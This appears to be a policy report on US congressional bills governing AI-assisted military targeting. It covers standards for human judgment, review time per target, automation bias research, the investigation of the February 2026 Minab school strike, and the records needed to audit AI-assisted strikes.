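| Meaningful human control | International debate on autonomous weapons | No agreed definition, but usually understanding, information and the ability to stop an attack | Disputed |
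| Ultimate human responsibility | Senator Kelly's bill and section 1647 of the Senate bill | The ability to understand the context, to supervise, intervene in or terminate the use of force, and to ensure that it is legal | No |

The directive does not define "appropriate". The US government has defended this at the UN talks on autonomous weapons, arguing that the right level of judgment differs between weapons and situations. A person can exercise that judgment well before the strike. Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to attack air-defense radars in a stretch of desert over the next 30 minutes. The commander has judged that the radars are lawful targets, that few civilians are nearby and that the weapon is reliable enough in those conditions. The munition then picks a radar and attacks it without anyone approving that strike. If the weapon has passed its reviews, this can satisfy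 the directive, because the commander exercised judgment in deciding to launch.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* applies a duty of care to people who authorize the use of a weapon, direct its use or operate it. An officer who authorizes a mission can therefore supply much of the judgment, even if the operator does little more than launch the weapon.

This flexibility makes sense because a ship's crew may not have time to approve every shot at a group of incoming missiles. But it gives Congress little to enforce. If an officer called a ten-second glance at a target appropriate during a large air campaign, nothing in the phrase would prove the officer wrong.

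"Meaningful human control" became common in the international debate after 2013, when the British advocacy group Article 36 promoted it. The term usually sets a higher standard. A paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, drawing on research into air-defense systems by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, says human oversight is meaningful only if people understand how the targeting system works, understand the situation around the target, and can scrutinize the machine's output. Someone could approve every strike and still fail this test if the software gave no reasons and there was no time to look for any. A crew that knew its missile defense system well might pass without approving each shot. Some campaigners, however, want a person to approve every attack.

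The term "ultimate human responsibility" comes from Kelly. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* defines it as the ability of a commander or operator to exercise "informed human agency" in the ways listed in the table. This definition is more useful to a tester than the word "appropriate", because a tester can check whether an operator can stop a weapon or explain what it is doing.

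The definition covers what people are able to do, so an operator who never looks at the screen could still meet it. It also guarantees human responsibility only "when appropriate given system design". A company could build a weapon that cannot receive signals after launch, and the Pentagon could then argue that nobody needs to be able to stop it. The qualifier has a practical basis, since crews cannot recall many ordinary missiles either, but Congress could exempt those missiles by name instead.

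The Senate bill combines two of the standards by requiring personnel to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment and systems to enable ultimate human responsibility, according to Arms Control Today. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the bill's ban on lethal force by autonomous weapons uses only the directive's phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment. The bill therefore describes in some detail what a weapon must allow people to do, but lets the Pentagon decide how much of that is required of them.

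Senators Coons and Reed tried to define levels of human judgment in the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026). The bill's two tiers are actually levels of danger, since the definitions don't specify anything a person must do in the stricter tier that is unnecessary in the other. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) uses yet another wording, "appropriate levels of human command responsibility". That could be weaker, because a commander can be responsible for a strike without having considered it.

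### How much time each target gets

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that holds hearings but does not write laws, examined military AI in September 2026. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, testified that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Military Times reported. She questioned whether a person supervising several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation and intervene in time, and said AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA added that this speed makes it hard to tell afterward whether anyone really exercised judgment. The witnesses gave expert opinions and had not measured how US targeting staff work.

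A rough calculation shows why time matters. The US reported hitting 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran, which is one about every 86 seconds. The time available for each target depends on how many people share the work and how much of it they finished before the war:

| Assumption | Time for each target |
|---|---|
| One officer approves all 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| Three officers divide the approvals | About 4 minutes |
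| Twenty teams divide the reviews | About 29 minutes |
| Twenty teams divide the reviews, having finished 800 before the war | About 2 hours 24 minutes |

All four rows assume that people work 24 hours without a break, that targets arrive at an even rate and that each takes the same effort to review. Real review times would vary a lot. Reviewing an isolated radar might take a few minutes, while reviewing a building in a city could take much longer.

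The last row is probably the most realistic in one respect, because the military had prepared many of its targets before the war. But staff would still need to check for changes since the earlier review. In the second row, even if the 20 teams had plenty of time, the officers who gave final approval might have only a few minutes for each target and have to trust the teams' work.

The calculation cannot show that the reviews were careless, because the Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed the targets or how long they took. It is more useful for estimating how many reviewers a standard would require. If each target needed an hour of a team's time, a day with 1,000 new targets would require about 42 teams working around the clock, or 125 teams on eight-hour shifts. The campaign's later pace of roughly 350 targets a day would require about 15 teams around the clock. Congress could ask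 the Pentagon for these staffing figures without asking about any particular strike.

In 2024, sources in the Israeli military told +972 Magazine that staff spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person flagged by Lavender, a system that scores people in Gaza by how likely they are to be militants, which was just long enough to check whether the target was male. The Israeli military said the magazine had exaggerated the role of its AI tools, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians*. At 20 seconds each, an officer who approved every name would approve 180 people an hour. If the system was wrong about 10 percent of them, as the magazine also reported, 18 of those approvals would be mistakes.

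None of the Senate's AI bills sets a minimum review time. ARI proposes a minimum of five seconds before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defense. It bases that figure partly on a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, and argues that people cannot form even a minimal picture of a situation in less than about three seconds.

Five seconds would give an operator some chance to stop an obvious mistake, but reading a traffic scene is much simpler than establishing whether a building is still a barracks. The rule would also do almost nothing for targets that Maven proposes, because even one officer approving all 1,000 would have far more than five seconds for each. Staff might come to treat a longer minimum as the normal review time. For planned strikes, it would probably be better to specify what a reviewer must check and provide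 enough staff to do it.

### Evidence that people defer to machines

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it properly. The best-known military examples come from the Patriot air-defense system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the first case, ARI notes, the operator had less than ten seconds to deal with what turned out to be a British Tornado jet. The Army then told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would take a deliberate human step. In the second case, an officer ordered launchers to ready status in preparation, either not knowing or having forgotten that this would make the system fire automatically.

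ARI treats the second case as an example of people ratifying a machine's decision. The case looks at least as much like a failure of training and design, because the officer does not seem to have meant to approve an attack. A rule requiring a human step will not help much if the person misunderstands what the step does.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested deference to a machine's advice. They asked students and online volunteers to identify people in a simulated drone mission as enemies or civilians and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their answers in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent after they heard the robot's advice.

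Trained professionals also defer to AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six written cases with advice from a language model. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. This group scored 73 percent on diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85 percent for those who received the unaltered advice.

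Michael Horowitz, who led the directive's 2023 revision, has studied who is most likely to defer to AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with help from either a human or an AI adviser. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which leveled off among those who knew the most. The study did not test training, but its results suggest that a brief introduction to Maven could leave some users too confident in it.

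None of these experiments tested military targeting staff. Targeting staff know their subject better than the volunteers did and may face consequences for a mistake, which could make them more careful. They may also be tired and short of time, and ARI cites research in which time pressure made automation bias worse. The experiments are good evidence that some errors will get through an approval step, but they cannot be used to estimate how many a Maven user would miss.

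The Pentagon could test how well human review catches errors by putting known mistakes into its exercises. It could give staff working at wartime speed 100 wrong recommendations among many correct ones and count how many of the wrong ones they rejected. Mysyshyn recommended testing systems under realistic time pressure. Kelly's bill would require public testing standards with benchmarks for "human-machine team performance", but only for AI in autonomous weapons. Targeting software needs such a benchmark at least as much, because a person's review is its main safeguard.

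### Using an error rate instead

Senator Slotkin's waiver, which the Senate committee dropped, would have depended on whether a weapon made more mistakes than trained operators. The U.S. Senate (2026) text defines a mistake as a result "inconsistent with commander intent" and requires the comparison to use the operators' documented error rate for equivalent work "under equivalent conditions".

This test is attractive because it measures results. If a machine made fewer mistakes than people, requiring human judgment could lead to more deaths. But a machine whose accuracy stays the same can look excellent in one place and terrible in another.

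Suppose a tool examines 10,000 objects, of which 1 percent are military, and is 95 percent accurate on both military and civilian objects. It correctly flags 95 of the 100 military objects. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 9,900 civilian ones, which is 495. About 84 percent of its flags are therefore wrong, although the tool is 95 percent accurate. The result changes with the mix of objects:

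| Military share of the 10,000 objects | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 84% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 32% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 5% |

A test range with equal numbers of tanks and trucks would resemble the bottom row, and a city might be closer to the top one. Slotkin's requirement for equivalent conditions is therefore essential. The Pentagon would have to test people and machines on the same mix of objects, and on a mix similar to what the weapon would encounter where it planned to use it. It should also report missed targets and false alarms separately, because in the 1 percent example a tool that never flagged anything would be 99 percent accurate.

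A careful reviewer could remove most of the wrong flags before any strike. If the reviewer kept every correct flag and rejected nine in ten of the wrong ones, about 50 wrong flags would remain alongside the 95 correct ones. If automation bias led the reviewer to reject only half of the wrong flags, about 248 would remain. The quality of human review could therefore greatly affect the number of civilians at risk.

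The human error rate may be hard to document. At the Lantos hearing, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, asked how much the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. The early Maven tests on tanks show that testers can compare analysts with software, but the reported figures do not include how often either mistook something else for a tank.

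The phrase "commander intent" is also a difficulty. If a commander orders a strike on a building that an old map marks as a barracks, and the weapon destroys it, the weapon has arguably done what the commander intended even if the building is now a school. Senator Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026), defines error more broadly by including excessive collateral damage in its definition of an unintended engagement. Slotkin's test would be stronger with a similar definition.

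The test also doesn't account for scale. If a machine has the same error rate as a human team but handles ten times as many targets, it will make ten times as many mistakes. A flawed model can repeat the same mistake in every unit that uses it, whereas people's errors vary.

The Coons-Reed exemption for "safer and more reliable" weapons also sets a performance test. It applies to weapons that no operator continuously monitors, and compares them with approved alternatives under continuous human supervision. This comparison is better than Slotkin's in one way, because the realistic alternative to an unsupervised machine is usually a person working with a machine. But the bill doesn't require the secretary to show an error rate or make the comparison under equivalent conditions.

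An error-rate test would work best in addition to a requirement for human judgment. A weapon that performs worse than trained people should probably not enter service, however closely people supervise it. But a weapon that matches people in a test could still encounter conditions the testers did not anticipate, and someone needs to be able to notice when that happens.

### Training and the loss of skills

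People can only correct a machine if they know how to do the work themselves. *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, describes the aim of the two bills as protecting "the human skills that AI cannot replace". The Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act would require regular tests of whether operators can identify targets, assess threats and carry out attacks manually. Operators would also practice without satellite navigation or reliable communications, and retrain when the software changed.

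Retraining matters because experience with one version of a model may not carry over to the next. Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, told the Lantos commission that small changes in the input to a statistical AI system can produce very different outputs. An analyst who has learned when to distrust an older, rule-based program may not recognize how a newer one fails. Kelly's bill would also let operators report doubts about a system's reliability without fear of reprisal, so that other units could learn what one unit discovered.

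The WARP Act's study deals with skill loss over a longer period. It became section 1649 of the Senate bill. Bill Sponsor lists that section as an assessment of AI's effects on "warfighter skill retention and operational readiness". Section 1643 calls for a similar assessment of how the Pentagon's generative AI platform affects the department's workforce.

The best recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors at four clinics in Poland that had begun using AI to spot growths on video. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 percent before the clinics introduced AI to 22.4 percent afterward. Differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the drop. Still, the doctors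 were searching images for suspicious shapes, which is close to what an imagery analyst does.

If targeting staff lose skills in a similar way, a rule requiring human review will weaken the longer they use the software. Having staff regularly analyze some targets without AI would slow the loss and also produce the human error rates that Slotkin's test needs. This would take staff time in peacetime, but much less than trying to restore the skills during a war.

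Just Security points out that the bills don't describe what good training would involve or how it should deal with automation bias. Most focus on technical skill. Schiff's bill would also require operators to assess whether the system's outputs comply with the law, and Senator Gillibrand's would have staff send uncertain or unusual outputs for additional human review. Gillibrand's rule would help only when someone could see that an output was unusual, so errors the system reports with high confidence might still get through.

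### Whether more automation could reduce civilian harm

A serious argument against requiring more human judgment is that it could make war more dangerous for civilians. People get tired and frightened, and they overlook things. AI can check many more images than an analyst, and Feldstein told the Lantos commission that the technology can help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery.

The school in Minab shows how this might help. It was once inside the perimeter of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but a wall went up between them sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images. By 2026 the school had a website and was active on social media. A program that compared every target on an old list with recent images and public websites might well have flagged it. Software could run that comparison for 1,000 targets much faster than people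 could.

But a warning helps only if someone acts on it, and commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before that strike. A better rule might let the software's warnings block a strike temporarily. If an automated check found signs of a school, for example, staff would have to resolve them before anyone could approve the strike. People would still authorize every strike, and a false alarm would usually only delay one. The military would need an exception for urgent targets, such as a missile about to launch.

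It is harder to argue that a machine should authorize the attack. The Lantos commission opened its hearing with the story of Nick Ellison, an Army squad leader who saw two men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. Ellison made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his squad to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A system trained to recognize gunfire could have identified the weapon correctly and still recommended an attack. But a frightened soldier might also have shot them, so the story is better evidence for the value of context than for human judgment in general.

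Even accurate software may not protect civilians if commanders use it mainly to attack more targets. If AI cut the time needed to prepare a target from an hour to ten minutes, staff could spend the other 50 minutes checking that target, or they could prepare five more. The Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy lists "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" among its goals, and its 2026 strategy calls for redesigning military work around AI. Commanders following these strategies will probably feel more pressure to prepare the five extra targets than to check the first, unless a rule reserves some of the saved time for review.

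## What records are needed to review an AI-assisted strike

Without a record of the review, nobody can tell afterward whether staff used the time AI saved them to check a target. The clearest example is the strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a town in southern Iran, on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war. By early December the Pentagon had not published its investigation, and the public could not tell exactly what part AI had played.

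### The strike on the school in Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that draws on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

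By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the Revolutionary Guard compound that had once included it, and a 2018 satellite image shows a soccer pitch and play markings. The main US intelligence database, MIDB, still listed the site as a Guard facility. One American analyst had noticed the changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that did not connect to MIDB. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees both MIDB and its delayed replacement, MARS, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

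It is not clear which images the targeting staff used. The New York Times reported in June that their imagery was seven years old and did not show the school, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. But the walls and the soccer pitch were already visible from space in early 2019, seven years before the strike. The image may have been older or poorer than reported, which would be a failure to update the file, or someone may have looked at a clear image and not recognized a school, which would be a failure of analysis. Reviewers could tell which happened if they had a saved copy of the image.

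Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first day had shortened the time for finalizing targets. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", staff ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The warnings were part of the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets.

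Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike on the Iranian school. A preliminary assessment had reached the same conclusion by March 11, when OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that a formal investigation would include interviews with planners, commanders and those who carried out the strike. CNN reported, in a story published by KEYT, that a general from outside CENTCOM submitted a first version of the report in April, according to members of Congress, and that CENTCOM then held on to it. In October, sources said Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was still going on.

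The only published official findings come from the United Nations. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime (Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*). The mission's report, which is not binding, concluded that the US had not done everything feasible to verify the target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had made a similar argument in March. What was feasible depends on the information and time the planners had, so the legal question also depends on records that only the Pentagon holds.

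### What part AI played

Maven was part of the process that led to the strike, but no public evidence shows that an AI model mistook the school for a base. The site was already mislabeled in the intelligence database, and the wrong label carried over into Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported on March 11 that officials thought the strike probably reflected a common human error in wartime. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion from its own sources.

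In Bloomberg's September account, officials involved in the investigation said some CENTCOM staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected that. Palantir responded that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

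The officials and Palantir could both be right, because software can work as designed and still contribute to a bad strike if people skip a check because they think the software is doing it. That would be automation bias, although the claim rests for now on officials who spoke anonymously.

It is also unclear how the target was ranked. According to the Los Angeles Times, staff fed the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. An AI model may have ranked it, or ordinary software may have sorted the list by rules set by people. Planners may also have picked the site themselves and used Maven to record their choice. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* notes that Maven also proposes how to carry out a strike, so AI could have helped plan the attack without having helped choose the school. *How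 an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts are also hard to reconcile. If the targeting platform displayed warnings about old intelligence, staff had much the same alerts they supposedly expected from Maven. The warnings may have been in a different program, or different people may have seen them. An investigator could settle this quickly with a log showing who received each warning and who dismissed it.

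### The records an investigator would need

To find out whether AI contributed, an investigator would have to follow this one target through the whole process. That would take at least eight kinds of record:

| Record | What it would show about Minab | Why staff cannot recover it later |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Which AI models, if any, handled the target | Companies update and replace models |
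| Source data and their dates | How old the images and the military label were | Updates can overwrite old entries |
| Output and stated confidence | Whether software recommended the site, and how strongly | A second run can give a different answer |
| What the reviewer saw | Whether the screen showed the image's date or a warning | New software changes the display |
| Time spent | Whether anyone examined the site individually | Few people remember the minutes they spent on one target in a thousand |
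| Changes made | Whether anyone questioned or corrected the file | The final target list may omit earlier versions |
| Who approved | Which officer accepted the target, and on what information | Approval of a long list can hide who considered each entry |
| Damage assessment | What the missiles hit and whom they killed | People clear rubble, and witnesses move away |

The software version matters especially here because Palantir changed Maven after the strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the software now re-reviews the intelligence behind a target, flags inconsistencies that people may have missed, and has already caught some anomalies. An investigator who opened the Minab file in the current software might therefore see a warning that was not there on February 28.

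Models could soon change even faster. The House Armed Services Committee's May draft of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* sets a goal of making new AI systems available on department-wide platforms within 30 days of their public release. If the same pace applied to targeting software, the model staff use could change during a 38-day campaign.

Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, and saving a copy of all of them for every target would be wasteful. The log could instead list each item the software used, with its date, as long as the Pentagon preserved the original unchanged. It should also list the databases the software searched, because a log of only what Maven retrieved would not show that the analyst's note from 2019 existed, and that note may be the most important document in this case.

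The log has to record which program produced a confidence estimate and in what form, because reviewers need both to interpret it. If an image-recognition program is well calibrated, about 90 percent of the labels it scores at 0.9 will be right, and testers can check this against past results. A language model may instead output the phrase "high confidence", which may have no reliable connection to how often the model is right.

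Records of how long a file was open are useful but easy to misread. An officer can leave a file open during lunch, or discuss a target carefully in a meeting away from the screen. The records are more reliable for identifying very short reviews. If nobody had the Minab file open for more than ten seconds, it would be hard to argue that someone had studied it on screen.

Interviews can fill in some of what is missing from the logs, such as why staff thought Maven would detect old intelligence. But the people involved handled many targets that weekend and may have reason to protect themselves. An investigator who already has the logs can ask much better questions and check the answers.

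### Why a language model's answer may be hard to reproduce

A program that follows fixed rules normally gives the same result each time it runs on the same data. A language model generates its answer one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one partly at random, so a different choice early on can change the rest of the answer.

Suppose that in 5 percent of runs, a model would wrongly confirm that a certain site is military. An investigator who ran the same request 20 times would have about a 36 percent chance (0.95^20) of never seeing the error. The investigator might then conclude that the model was reliable on this target, even though it had made the mistake on the day of the strike. If the error did appear, the investigator would know that the model can make it, but still not know what the model wrote that day.

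Engineers can turn off the random choice so that the model always picks the most likely token, but its output can still vary. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the system is processing. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

A bigger problem is that the model's input includes more than the question an officer types. It can also include hidden instructions from the company, documents the software has retrieved, and earlier parts of the conversation. If the database entry for Minab has since changed, asking the same question now will give the model different facts.

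The Pentagon would therefore need to save the complete input, the model's version and settings, and the exact output. The output shows what the model wrote, and the other records help an investigator test why. For instance, the investigator could run the saved input several hundred times with the military label and several hundred times without it. If the model recommended a strike far more often with the label, the bad data probably caused the original answer. Asking the model to explain itself months later would be a poor substitute, because its new explanation might have little to do with how it produced that answer.

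### What the bills would record

Senator Gillibrand's bill comes closest to requiring such a log. It would require the Pentagon to set up logging, auditing and record retention "sufficient to support oversight, investigation, and after-action review" before a senior official could approve AI for lethal targeting. The Pentagon could test whether its records are sufficient in an exercise, by picking a target from the previous month and checking whether someone outside the unit could reconstruct how it was chosen.

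The bill does not specify which records to keep or for how long. The logging rule, like the bill's other requirements, applies "as appropriate to the application", so an official could approve a system that saved outputs but not what the reviewer saw. The people accountable for a system would also need a documented statement of the commander's intent, and enough information to understand the basis for significant outputs where technically feasible. These requirements would help establish who approved a strike and why, but they do not expressly require a record of how long anyone spent on it.

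Senator Schiff's rule on accountable commanders would help an investigator less, because one senior officer could be accountable for hundreds of strikes. Senator Kelly's protection for operators who report doubts might have encouraged someone at CENTCOM to report that colleagues were dismissing warnings, but only if that person saw this as a problem.

The anomalies that Maven's new function has caught would be ideal entries for the Senate bill's repository of failures and near misses, since each may be a target that would otherwise have gone forward with bad information. But Minab might not qualify as an AI failure, because if Maven passed on a wrong label as designed, the unit could decide that the software had not failed.

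Section 1502 of the House bill has a similar difficulty. The May draft, where it was section 1501, defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system does at least one of the following:

- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm;
- operates outside its approved limits;
- materially degrades the performance or reliability of a mission;
- operates in a way that could foreseeably have led to significant unintended harm.

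The Pentagon could argue that outdated intelligence, not the software, caused the harm at Minab. The fourth part of the definition supports a reasonable reply, because a system that presents a ten-year-old label without showing the label's age could foreseeably lead to a strike on civilians. But the Pentagon would be the first to apply the definition, and it might not report the case.

The House program has some strong features once an event counts as an incident. Troops, civilian employees and contractors, including the Palantir staff at CENTCOM's headquarters in Tampa, could report in good faith without retaliation. For certain incidents, the Pentagon would have to write a plan to correct the problem and confirm that any fixes were in place before it continued to use the system. The defense committees would get a yearly report from 2027 through 2031 on the number and types of incidents,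 trends and corrective actions, but it would not have to describe any particular strike.

Under the current wording, officials must judge what caused an event before they know whether they have to report it, but they may need the records to find the cause. Both chambers could fix this problem of definition by requiring the Pentagon to preserve the whole log and record a strike as an incident whenever there is a credible report of civilian harm and AI helped at any step. The Pentagon could determine later whether AI contributed to the harm.

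Section 1524 of the House bill would add rules on "auditability, traceability, and accountability" to the Pentagon's policy for targeting software. The eight records above would be a sensible minimum for those rules, but the Pentagon could choose a shorter list.

### Representative Ansari's amendment

Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, proposed requiring a report on the military's use of AI in the Iran strikes between February 28 and June 10. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would give the defense secretary 60 days after enactment to submit it to Congress. The report would have to describe how the military used AI, assess its accuracy and reliability, and evaluate any technical errors, false positives or false negatives and their consequences. It would also have to determine whether any system had selected targets or authorized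 attacks without a human confirming the decision in real time.

These are good questions, and the third would require the Pentagon to look for mistakes even if the overall results were good. The secretary would have to consult the director of national intelligence, which is useful because the error at Minab began in an intelligence database. But the amendment could not recover records that nobody saved. It also does not require an account of each strike that harmed civilians, and the Pentagon would be evaluating its own performance.

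Ansari submitted the amendment in mid-June to the House Rules Committee, which decides what amendments reach the floor. The committee proposed terms of debate that allowed votes only on listed amendments, but the full House rejected those terms 198-224 on June 30, according to the House Rules Committee's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026). It is unclear whether Ansari's amendment was on the list, or whether it got a vote before the House passed its bill on July 22. Even if the final NDAA included it and became law on December 31, the report would not be due until March 1, 2027, a year and a day after the strike on Minab.

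The House committee's bill does include a narrower provision, added by Representative Jacobs, that requires the Pentagon to give the committee its final report on Minab within 30 days of completing it. The Senate bill contains language meant to force the release of that report and other civilian harm investigations. The 30 days in the House bill do not begin while the Pentagon calls the investigation ongoing. It still did so in October, although officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been all but complete for months. A fixed date for an interim report would prevent this delay.

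### The civilian harm program

Civilian harm mitigation and response is the Pentagon's name for the policies and offices that try to prevent, investigate and answer for harm to civilians. The Biden administration expanded this work after a misidentification led to a drone strike that killed 10 civilians in Kabul in August 2021. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that, under Hegseth, the Pentagon cut a number of these teams by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people in total, and that CENTCOM's team went from 10 people to one.

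No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Officials blamed the cuts and a decision to leave the group out of planning. Such reviews had become routine in recent years, although no rule required them. A review would have mapped the civilian surroundings, assessed whether civilians were likely to be there and looked for a less dangerous way to attack. A reviewer with only the old images might still have missed the school, but at least one person would have had the job of looking for civilians.

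In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the wider program had lost staff, that its data platform had no funding and that its steering committee had gone dormant. The missing platform is the most serious problem for anyone studying AI, because without a common set of records, an investigator comparing how often AI-assisted strikes and other strikes harm civilians would have to collect files from each command separately. With the committee dormant, senior officials also have no regular meeting at which they must decide who will pay for the platform or follow up on an investigation.

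CENTCOM says it still takes this work seriously. Admiral Cooper told Congress in 2026 that the command was focusing on improving it, and in October CENTCOM hosted technical experts and some allies at a symposium on reducing civilian harm. A symposium could improve procedures, but one person cannot check the targets for a campaign as large as the one in Iran. Congress could fund the data platform by name in an appropriations act and require it to link each report of civilian harm to the targeting log for the strike involved.

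### Secrecy, workload and sampling

The Pentagon has good reasons to keep most of these logs secret. An enemy could use them to learn which sites the US had found, how clearly they showed up on US sensors and what kinds of disguise work against US software. These risks are a reason to restrict who can read the logs, but the Pentagon can still keep a complete record without publishing it.

Ansari's amendment and section 1502 both call for an unclassified report that may have a classified annex. Members of the defense committees and cleared staff could read about individual strikes in the annex, but the Pentagon might put everything of interest there. Congress could prevent this by requiring a few totals to be public, such as the number of strikes in which AI ranked or recommended the target, how many of those led to credible reports of civilian harm, and how often staff dismissed a warning.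 An enemy would probably learn very little from totals for a whole campaign.

Detailed logs could also make people defensive. A reviewer who knows that someone may check how long a file was open could leave it open without reading it, or avoid writing down a doubt. The military has dealt with a similar problem in aviation by separating safety investigations that promise witnesses confidentiality from investigations that can lead to discipline. It could do the same with targeting logs, while still allowing prosecutors to investigate suspected crimes.

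The workload depends on whether staff or software keeps the records. If staff spent five minutes filling in a form for each of 1,000 targets, the first day in Iran would have required 83 hours of extra work, when staff could least spare the time. Software can save most of the same information automatically. Storing text would also be cheap. At roughly four characters per token, the nearly two billion tokens a day cited in Cameron Stanley's court declaration come to about eight gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary memory stick. Images and video take up far more space, but the Pentagon would need to preserve only one copy of each.

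Reading the logs would take more effort than keeping them. The US reported striking 13,000 targets in 38 days, which would be impractical to review in full, but a random sample of 2 percent would be 260 targets. At four hours each, the reviews would take one person about half a year, or six people about a month.

A sample that size would be good at finding common problems. If 1 percent of the targets had badly outdated files, the sample would have about a 93 percent chance of including at least one of them. For a problem affecting one target in a thousand, the chance would fall to about 23 percent. The sample would have had a 2 percent chance of including the school in Minab. The Pentagon would therefore also need to review every strike with a credible report of civilian harm, and use the random sample to look for unreported errors.

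## Contract terms as limits on military AI

The Pentagon needs AI companies' cooperation to keep good records, because those companies build the models and sometimes run them. A company's contract can determine who may change a model, who monitors it and what the military may use it for. Congress has set few rules on these points, so the Pentagon and a small number of companies have settled them in private negotiations. Talks with Anthropic broke down in February 2026, when the company refused to drop two limits on the use of Claude. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two sides were still in court in early December.

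### The July 2025 agreements

AI companies usually publish policies that list what customers may not do with their models. These limits can also apply to the military when it buys a model, unless the two sides agree to change them. A company's policy, which Congress did not vote on, can then become the most specific rule on a military use of AI.

The Pentagon signed its first large agreements with the leading model companies in the summer of 2025. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025) names Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and gives $200 million as the most the Pentagon could spend on each agreement. All four were two-year other transaction agreements, according to Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD's Biggest AI Deal Yet*.

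An other transaction agreement is a deal made outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for contracts. Congress allows these agreements partly to attract companies that would not accept the usual paperwork. The two sides write most of the terms themselves, including how to settle disputes and when either can leave. If a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can often move to production with the same company without a new competition.

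In 2025 the Pentagon had to give the defense committees advance notice of a prototype agreement only if it expected the agreement to cost more than $500 million. Each of the four agreements was well below that amount, although together they could reach $800 million.

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that the news site obtained through a lawsuit. The AI companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", brief officials on their models and forecast the risks of future ones. In return, they could receive test data and briefings on military operations.

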